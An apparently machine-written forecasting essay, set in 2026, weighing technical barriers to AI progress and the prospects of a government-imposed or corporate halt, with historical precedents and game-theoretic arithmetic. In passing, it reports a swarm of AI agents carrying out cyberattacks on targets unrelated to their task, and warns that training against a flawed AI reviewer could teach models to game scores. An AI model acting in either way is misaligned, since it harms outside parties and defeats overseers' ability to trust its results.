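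The obvious substitute is synthetic data, or text generated by models, but training on it can make models worse. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) describes a 2024 study in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues, in which models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lost rare cases and drifted towards the average. Simple sampling explains much of this. If a fact appears once in every *n* documents, a random sample of *n* documents has about a 37% chance of missing it. A model can't reproduce a fact that was missing from its training data, so losses build up with each generation.

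Developers can avoid most of this by keeping human text in the training data and filtering what models write. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a company can generate a thousand solutions and keep only those that reach it. The filter adds information the model lacked about which attempts were right. Where no automatic check exists, companies pay experts. 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, reports an 18-fold rise in revenue at Snorkel AI, which has specialists write rules for generating and labelling data. In one project, a cancer centre used eight rules and 3,200 expert-labelled records to build a patient-screening model with 93% accuracy. Patient screening is a narrow task, so this result is only weak evidence that expert-made data could replace web data for general models.

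The shortage is therefore real, and the forecast period has barely begun. So far, developers have worked around the shortage most easily in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answers.

### The plateau in pretraining

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. That December, he argued that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to supply training data. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for developers that July.

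Smaller visible gains did not mean that the scaling laws had broken. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error falls roughly as

error ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

where *C* is training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11%, and each costs ten times as much as the one before. Disappointing returns per dollar are what this law predicts.

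The time horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to about four in 2025, as reasoning at run time and reinforcement learning supplied new gains. If pretraining had been the only important source of progress, AI should have improved more slowly that year. Pretraining also kept helping. In October 2026 Todd judged that it was still working, along with reinforcement learning, run-time reasoning and scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent. Anthropic's scores also jumped with its larger Mythos model, though outsiders can't tell how much of such a jump comes from pretraining, because companies improve every stage at once.

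People were still making this claim in late 2026. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) reported a Stanford study's conclusion that scaling was hitting limits. In the same month, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no strong diminishing returns. METR's finding deserves somewhat more weight on near-term progress because METR's staff saw internal data, although the assessment covers only one company.

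### The reaction to GPT-5

Many people expected GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be as large an advance as GPT-4. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, reported METR's initial measurements. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, up from a previous record of 1 hour 50 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20. A commenter, β-redex, took the 80% figure as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose accelerating curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. β-redex doubted that any model that year would have eight times GPT-5's horizon.

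That prediction was correct, but nine months after GPT-5's release, METR published an 80% horizon for Mythos that was more than seven times GPT-5's initial figure. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks, but it implies a doubling about every three months. Although GPT-5 was good evidence against one steep curve, it was poor evidence that growth would stay slow.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, argued in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that agents had failed to spread beyond programming. He described ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying to choose an item from a drop-down menu. Marcus told Newport that the technology behind these agents would never deliver what companies had promised. Newport was right that agents had not arrived on time, but one failure with a menu is weak evidence of a permanent limit. By the end of 2025, the best AI score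 on a test of simple computer use was already 72.6%.

### Limits of reinforcement learning

Karpathy's objection that the model learns very little from each attempt is about efficiency. Another objection implies a ceiling. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning and gave each of them many attempts at the same problems. If a model has a chance *p* of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

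1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models did better when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models more likely to produce answers they could already produce.

On that view, gains should fade once a model reliably finds whatever the underlying model could find by luck. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, which makes a low limit implausible. But nobody has shown whether the underlying models could have found those solutions with enough guesses, and better pretraining may since have raised the limit.

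Reinforcement learning may also have been unusually cheap to expand at first, as the forecast of a return to seven-month doublings assumed, but so far it has mostly helped AI progress. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) attributes part of the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning making progress easier than before.

The need to score results is a harder limit. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is difficult to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. AI's advances in mathematics and programming don't remove this difficulty.

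### LeCun and Chollet on missing abilities

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models could not become reliable or learn how the physical world works from text alone. In a 2022 interview, he said that even a far more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were answering such questions correctly by 2023.

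In a talk that year, LeCun gave a mathematical reason why models that write one word at a time were doomed. If each word has a chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* words is right is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* is 0.1%, a 1,000-word answer is right 37% of the time and a 10,000-word answer almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the model can't recover from mistakes. A model that catches and fixes 99% of them has an effective error rate of 0.001%, so its 10,000-word answers are right about 90% of the time. Reasoning models do correct themselves. Errors still accumulate, which is one reason success falls as tasks get longer, but the error rate has not stayed fixed over time. If failures occur at a constant rate within a task, the growth of the 50% horizon from 2 seconds to 40 hours means that this rate has fallen 72,000-fold.

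LeCun set a clearer deadline in January 2025, when he predicted that something else would replace the current kind of language model at the centre of AI systems in three to five years. He has since left Meta to found a company that builds models of the physical world. The prediction can't be graded until 2028 at the earliest, and progress in language models since he made it is only indirect evidence against it.

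François Chollet made a narrower argument that could be tested. In 2019, while an engineer at Google, he defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills and published ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it. He argued that language models would do badly on ARC however large they became, because they mainly retrieve patterns from training. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76%, or 88% with far more computation per puzzle.

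The jump came from reasoning at run time, which supports Chollet's view that larger models of the old kind would not be enough. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of ARC's public puzzles. The barrier was real, but developers got past it within months of the first reasoning model. Chollet's team released a harder version in March 2025, on which o3 scored about 3%. By that December the best models scored above 50%. Chollet had proposed that AI will have reached human level when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, the most important trend is that AI solves each new version sooner after its release.

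### Learning on the job

In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave as his main reason for longer timelines that language models don't learn on the job the way people do. An employee improves over months through feedback, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, and what it works out in one conversation is lost unless the software saves it as notes. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by 2032.

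If Patel is right, AI should perform more like a capable newcomer than an experienced colleague. METR's small comparison fits this, since AI's performance was in line with the outside contractors' times, not the regular maintainers'. Companies work around the problem with longer inputs, saved notes and frequent new models, but these workarounds are imperfect. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that even agents with a running research log drifted from explicit instructions within six days.

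This barrier remains, but time horizons have still reached about a working week. It may not have mattered much yet, because even a human newcomer learns only a little in a week. If on-the-job learning is essential, time horizons should become harder to extend as they pass a month, which is roughly when new employees start to be useful.

### What past barriers imply about the next one

On LessWrong and similar forums, some people cite this history to argue that developers have overcome every barrier so far and will overcome the next. Others cite it to argue that each workaround uses up an easy option, so the next barrier will be harder.

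A standard formula makes the optimistic lesson precise. If developers have got past *n* barriers out of *n*, and nothing else is known about the rate of success, the chance that they get past the next *k* as well is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1)

Four successes give an 83% chance of getting past the next barrier and a 63% chance of getting past the next three. But the successes were not separate, because run-time reasoning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks got developers past the plateau in pretraining, ARC, and much of the problem of accumulating errors. If all that counts as one success, the chances fall to 67% and 40%. The list of barriers is also unrepresentative, because people remember bold predictions that failed and may forget methods that researchers quietly abandoned.

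**Moore's law partly supports both lessons.** In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. For decades engineers predicted that the latest obstacle would end the doublings, and they were repeatedly wrong. In the 1980s, for example, many expected that manufacturers could not use light to print features smaller than about a micrometre, but shorter wavelengths and better optics eventually made it possible to print features dozens of times smaller.

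Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose for decades and then almost stopped rising around 2004. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage as transistors shrank, so faster chips would have overheated. They put several processors on each chip instead, which helped only with work that a program could split up. The computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson estimate that the performance of a single processor grew 52% a year until 2003, 23% a year until 2011 and less than 4% a year by 2018. The number of transistors on a chip kept rising, though Intel said in 2015 that the number on its chips was taking about two and a half years to double.

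The effort needed to sustain Moore's law also supports the pessimistic lesson. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that each doubling of chip density took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Easy options had run out, but growth continued because the industry hired more people. AI companies are also adding research effort, some of it from AI itself, so steady progress doesn't show that ideas are as easy to find as before. However, using up easy options has not slowed AI progress so far, and reinforcement learning opened up new ones.

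The history of chips gives little support to predictions that all AI progress will stop at once. It gives more support to the idea that one kind of ability could stall while others keep improving, especially if the critic can identify a specific cause and the substitute method works only for some tasks.

### Checkable and open-ended work

The strongest current argument about methods has that form. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they question whether success on checkable tasks will carry over to the judgement that AI research requires.

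Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. The team took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the resulting papers on a six-point scale. One scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

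The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on engineering errors, but the failures were in judgement. The agents proposed sensible hypotheses similar to the human authors' own, then dropped them after weak tests on small datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats but did not reconsider the design.

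The sample is small, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. Repeating one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so a fault in one model or its software is a less likely explanation. Newer models may do better. Narayanan, a co-author of the experiment, has written that AI might overcome its limits in creativity and judgement in the near future.

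If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their scores for reinforcement learning, which would make open-ended work partly checkable. The AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human experts found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight. Training against a flawed reviewer could teach models to raise their scores without doing better research.

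**The boundary between what AI can and can't do is less clear than this argument implies.** New proofs require original ideas, and AI now produces such proofs, so originality alone can't be the obstacle. Some checkable work is also still hard for AI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models.

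The evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence that it is growing. Naam argues that horizons on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends implied. But Naam's conversion gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, while METR's direct measurements were on track for about six hours at the end of the year. The conversion therefore seems to exaggerate the gap at least fourfold. Kwa and colleagues found no widening gap between messy and clean work on their automatically scored tasks. Repeated tests on the same open-ended work would better show whether the gap is growing than further comparisons between different measures.

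| Test | Result that would support a lasting barrier | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the questions of unpublished papers | Experts keep rejecting the results while benchmark scores rise | Experts accept results on many different questions |
| Designing new AI evaluations for METR | Several more generations of models produce nothing useful | Staff adopt a growing share of the designs |
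| Training models against AI reviewers | AI reviewers' scores rise but human experts' scores do not | Both rise together |
| Research work inside AI companies | Success stalls on vaguely defined tasks | Success rises about as fast as on well-defined tasks |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled person a few days. People still decide which ideas to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, also working under human supervision. If that system still depended on people to choose every promising direction, that would support Kapoor and colleagues, even if OpenAI declared the goal met.

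A lasting gap might not slow AI research much. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving a measurable score. Anthropic's models were already improving faster in 2026, while people still supplied the judgement that agents lacked.

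## Whether governments or companies would stop AI development

Forecasters can't predict a halt by extending a trend, as they might for a shortage of chips or data, because a halt requires a decision. They have to judge what governments and companies would do under pressure. The events of 2026 made a deliberate slowdown more plausible, but by early December no government had ordered a halt and no leading company had begun one.

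### What a halt needs

A lasting halt needs enough people who want it, an actor with the power to impose it, a definition of what has to stop, a way to check compliance, and a reason for rivals not to continue. These conditions tend to occur together, because a public that badly wanted a halt would push governments to use their power and pay for inspections. Multiplying the conditions' individual probabilities, which would give 33% if each were 80%, therefore understates the chance of a halt.

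Many Americans already want AI development to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. People who want slower progress may not want a halt, and a poll like this doesn't measure what they would give up to get one. Few Americans named technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025.

No single actor can stop everyone. A company can stop only its own work. The US government could stop most of the leading developers, and it has some leverage over the others because the most advanced chips depend on a few firms in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. But it has shown little wish to use that power. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that President Trump intended to "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI. Governments may also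 be too slow. Amodei compares political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the extremely slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

Defining what has to stop is difficult because every simple definition has a weakness. A limit on training compute is easy to state, but it weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then within two years a limit set today would allow models that would now need nine times the limit to train. A limit on abilities avoids that problem but depends on tests that are becoming less reliable. Governments could also restrict the use of AI in AI research, which would directly target the way AI speeds up its own development, but they would need detailed knowledge of what happens inside companies.

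Checking compliance with a halt is easier for data centres than for research. Satellites can spot a data centre that uses as much power as a city, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors inside the companies could find out. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that this can work, although the company kept much of the evidence secret. The United States and China have no such arrangement with each other.

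Rivals might hold back because they fear the technology, have signed a treaty, or face threats of sanctions or a loss of chips. Fear of the technology is the most durable reason, because it gives a country some motive to comply even when nobody is checking.

### The case against a halt

The best-known attempt at a voluntary pause failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. The letter was not binding, and no leading company paused. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and in July Musk launched his own AI company.

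This is good evidence that a petition alone won't stop AI companies, but weaker evidence about a law or a treaty, or about what companies would do now that AI is far more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable now.

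Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* reports that the version in force from 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. Anthropic's stated reason was that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. According to *Time* magazine, the company would now pause only if its leaders judged both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Neither version was legally binding, and the company could rewrite both. Forecasters should therefore put little weight on voluntary pledges, since the company best known for them gave one up without ever pausing under it.

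Competition discourages anyone from stopping alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Their view carries some weight because they want the option to slow down. Companies also stand to lose a lot of money by stopping. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while it described a potential market of $30 trillion. A halt would destroy only part of that value, because companies could keep selling existing models, but investors have paid for much more than those models.

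In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. Only the first bears on whether a halt is feasible, while the others explain why he doesn't want one. As the head of Anthropic, which would have to agree to a halt, Amodei knows a lot about what AI companies would accept, but he also has a large stake in the answer. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but nobody outside the company could enforce that.

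### What changed in 2026

AI staff acted first, releasing *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signers, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause, and signing did not commit them or their employers to anything.

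Amodei called for a slowdown in September because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who have since started work. Amodei thinks the limits will need government support, partly because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult. Karpf reports that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably without making a commitment.

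At the end of November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. In the meantime Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and is delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while its other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the waiting period but estimates that even the longer wait in the proposal would postpone the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

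Amodei's proposals to pace AI development make a slowdown more likely, but their effect on the chance of a halt is less clear. A halt would need evaluators and a power to block training, but a modest law might satisfy voters who would otherwise have demanded more. Laws already in force, such as California's SB 53, require developers to produce safety plans and incident reports but don't limit the speed of progress.

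**Talks between the United States and China have produced few commitments.** Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). At their September meeting in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Mills reports that no binding agreement on AI followed. At the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

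Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Even if both governments followed this principle, it would not slow AI development. Of these steps, the only one that clearly bound companies was the United States' decision, just before the Shenzhen summit, to tighten its limits on exports of advanced AI chips. That may slow Chinese developers, but it could also make China less willing to cooperate.

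Britain's proposal is at an earlier stage. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 to reach a deal in 2027. This "Manchester Compact" would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). No country is bound by it yet, and none of those measures would halt development. Supporters of a halt can, however, cite a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

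### Technologies that people have restrained

The best-known case that a halt is possible is *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) by Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts. Grace argued that societies often slow or give up valuable technologies, sometimes without a treaty, so it is wrong to assume that anything useful will get built. Common examples include nuclear power, nuclear testing, genetic research, human cloning and supersonic airliners.

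The United States gave up most of its planned expansion of nuclear power, at considerable cost, without ever banning the technology. US utilities ordered around 40 reactors in 1973, but after 1978 they ordered no more for about 30 years, and they cancelled more than 100 earlier orders. Stricter regulation raised costs, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 hardened public opposition. Plants that were already running or nearly finished still supply about a fifth of US electricity. Other countries kept building, including France, which built about 50 reactors after 1974.

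Biologists accepted a much shorter pause. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied, although the request was not binding. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, then relaxed them within a few years. By 1978 a company had used the technique to make human insulin. The 1974 pause is the closest precedent for one that researchers start themselves, but few laboratories were involved and they lost little by waiting. The pause also did not restrain military work, and in the same decade the Soviet Union secretly applied genetic engineering to biological weapons, in breach of a treaty it had joined.

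After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning of humans. A 2005 United Nations declaration against it was not binding, and the United States still has no federal ban. Even so, there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. Few people wanted the technology much, and trying it on humans would have been dangerous, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

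Nuclear testing is the most relevant case because of its military value. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The treaty they signed in 1963 lasted much longer. It banned tests in the air, underwater and in space, where other countries could detect them, but allowed tests underground because the three countries could not agree on inspections. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The world's nuclear arsenal still roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986. A 1996 treaty that would ban all tests has never entered into force, but from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon.

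Supersonic airliners were easier to give up. Congress stopped funding an American one in March 1971, and in 1973 regulators banned civil supersonic flights over US land because of the noise. Britain and France flew Concorde from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service. Poor economics probably did as much as the rules to end supersonic passenger travel, while air forces kept their supersonic jets.

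| Technology | What stopped | Cost of stopping | Visible to outsiders | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | New orders, for about 30 years | High | Yes | Low for power plants |
| Recombinant DNA | Certain experiments, for seven months | Low | Hardly | Potentially high |
| Human cloning | Attempts to create a baby, still banned in many countries | Low | Not reliably | Very low |
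| Nuclear tests | Tests above ground, then nearly all tests | Moderate | Yes, with monitoring | Very high |
| Supersonic airliners | The US programme and flights over US land | Modest | Yes | Low for airliners |
| Advanced AI | Nothing so far | Very high | Data centres yes, research hardly | High |

None of these technologies matches AI on all three features. Where the military value was very high, governments gave up the part that others could detect and continued with the rest. A similar agreement on AI might limit the largest training runs but leave research on algorithms alone, which would slow AI development without halting it.

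**The list shows that people have restrained some technologies, but not how often restraint succeeds.** To estimate that, someone would have to choose technologies before looking at what happened to them, for example every technology since 1850 that promised both large profits and a military advantage. That sample would include aircraft, missiles and computers, and nobody halted any of them. In 1899 governments agreed to ban the dropping of explosives from balloons for five years, but several major powers refused to renew the ban in 1907, and German airships were bombing London by 1915. A sample of famous technologies would also be biased, though, because people seldom remember technologies abandoned early. The precedents thus support some chance of a halt, but they make halts look more common than they probably are for technologies like AI.

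Past halts in other technologies also bear on whether AI development would restart after a pause. *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026) argues that stopping too little is a far worse mistake than stopping too much, and that there is little risk of AI development never restarting. It compares the opposite view to a person on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. wolajacy does fear a permanent stop, and considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Recombinant DNA research recovered within months, whereas US reactor orders stopped for three decades. Pauses can therefore last much longer than anyone planned, but in both cases the knowledge survived and others could continue the work.

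### A single company pausing alone

If governments do not act, a company could still stop on its own. In autumn 2026, writers on LessWrong disagreed sharply about whether that would help. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticised a strategy he called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". As he describes the strategy, companies worried about AI's dangers should stop regardless of what their rivals do, their employees should quit, and worried countries should restrict AI even if others race ahead.

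Alexander's first choice is a global pause (Plan A). If that fails, his Plan C is for the most safety-minded companies to stay ahead and then pause together just before AI becomes superintelligent. They would pause for as long as their joint lead over the next competitor lasted and use the time for alignment research, which tries to make AI reliably do what people intend. The most advanced AI systems could help with this research. A company that stopped now would have no lead left for a later pause. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, adds that only companies with a comfortable lead can take demanding precautions, so if the leaders paused, firms that take more risks would move ahead. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored Decker's post, although Decker says the sponsor had no influence on it.

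Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company stops capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and invites other companies to join. If none do, it resumes, having lost only part of its lead.

Simple arithmetic shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that a company pauses for *m* months and that, if its rivals join, the joint pause lasts *D* months. If every month is equally useful for safety, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance that rivals join is greater than

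*m*/(*m* + *D*)

For a two-month attempt that could lead to a one-year joint pause, the threshold is 14%. Alexander thinks the last months before superintelligence are worth much more than ordinary months. If each is worth three ordinary months, a failed attempt loses the equivalent of six months and the threshold rises to 33%. So Irving's plan can make sense even if it will probably fail, but not if rivals are almost certain to continue.

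Irving also disputes that companies would more readily agree to pause if the agreement were conditional on others pausing too. A conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. This is a fair point, but it also counts against Irving's own plan, because a company that has paused needs the same kind of evidence to decide when to resume.

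Lifland proposes something similar for countries. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly if China seemed determined to race. Unilateral moves like this had mixed results during the Cold War. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. It resumed in February 1987 because the Americans had kept testing. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later. The present rivalry over AI has more in common with 1985 than with 1991, when relations were much warmer and neither side expected to lose much by the cuts.

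**Others doubt that staying ahead is any different from racing.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a global pause probably won't happen, so many of the good outcomes may depend on something like Plan C. He still expects that reasonable calls to stop would help Plan C too, though he isn't sure. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more critical. He argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) that Plan C amounts to racing in practice, because every developer can tell itself that it is the responsible one.

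*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that people who hate war don't ask Ukraine to surrender, and that people who want nuclear disarmament don't ask one country to disarm alone. Pace responds by imagining a world in which firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone, so a country that stockpiles them to forestall a dangerous rival adds to the danger. Which analogy fits depends on whether a careful company could control the AI it built. Unlike an ally's weapons, which can deter an enemy, a superintelligent AI that its makers can't control doesn't protect anyone.

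A pause by one company looks unlikely soon. Anthropic, the most obvious candidate, has dropped its commitment and argued publicly against pausing. *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]*, a story about such a pause, points out that companies rarely halt a profitable product unless forced to. A real pause would therefore be a striking warning, but a story can't show how rivals or governments would respond.

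### Whether calling a halt impossible makes it so

Supporters of a halt often object that confident claims of impossibility are self-fulfilling, because if company leaders and officials believe that nobody else will stop, they won't try to stop either.

Game theory can show when this is right. Suppose that a country values a joint stop at 10, racing ahead while its rival stops at 8, a race between both at 3, and stopping while its rival races at 0. Joining a rival that has stopped gains it 2, and stopping alone loses it 3. It should therefore stop if it thinks the chance that its rival will stop is above

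3/(2 + 3) = 60%

Two countries with these values could both race or both stop, depending on what each expects the other to do. If the claim that a halt is impossible were widely believed, both could end up in a race that neither wants. But if each country valued racing ahead alone at 12, it would race whatever it expected the other to do, so only enforcement or a change in what the countries want could produce a halt.

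It isn't clear which of these situations the United States and China are in. Both governments say that humans must keep control of AI, which suggests some shared fear, but they also treat AI as a contest. There is better evidence that expectations matter among companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Amodei changed his mind in only a few months, and rivals publicly welcomed his proposal within days.

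People who oppose a halt can use the same argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the idea that AI will inevitably bring doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". In each case, the argument is a reason to be careful about public statements, but it is not evidence that the pessimistic forecast is wrong. A forecaster who raises their stated probability of a halt to encourage one will be less accurate unless the forecast changes what governments do. A statement from the head of a leading AI company might have that effect, but a LessWrong post is unlikely to.

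## Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown

Some of the most quoted dates for advanced AI apply only if companies and governments do not deliberately slow its development. People often repeat these dates without that condition, so estimates of how soon advanced AI could arrive sound like predictions of when it will. This makes the forecasters seem to expect faster progress than they actually do.

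### How the condition gets lost

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not made clear whether its forecast dates allowed for government intervention. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but the forecasters had not thought much about it, and some had assumed that there would be no intervention. They decided that from then on their dates would be for development that went "as fast as is technically feasible", which they thought more informative than trying to allow for every possible degree of slowdown.

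By November, Lifland and colleagues had changed their wording again, to the looser assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run breaks the August condition but may be too small to break the November one.

In the November post, the condition appears in brackets after the forecast for replacing human AI researchers. The next sentence gives the 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 without repeating the condition, so anyone who quotes only that sentence leaves it out. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, gave the range correctly but then wrote "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027", which turned a conditional forecast with roughly even odds into a flat prediction. This does not affect Tadepalli's own argument, which is technical. He doubts that AI able to do AI research would quickly match experts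 in every other field, because that may require data from outside AI research.

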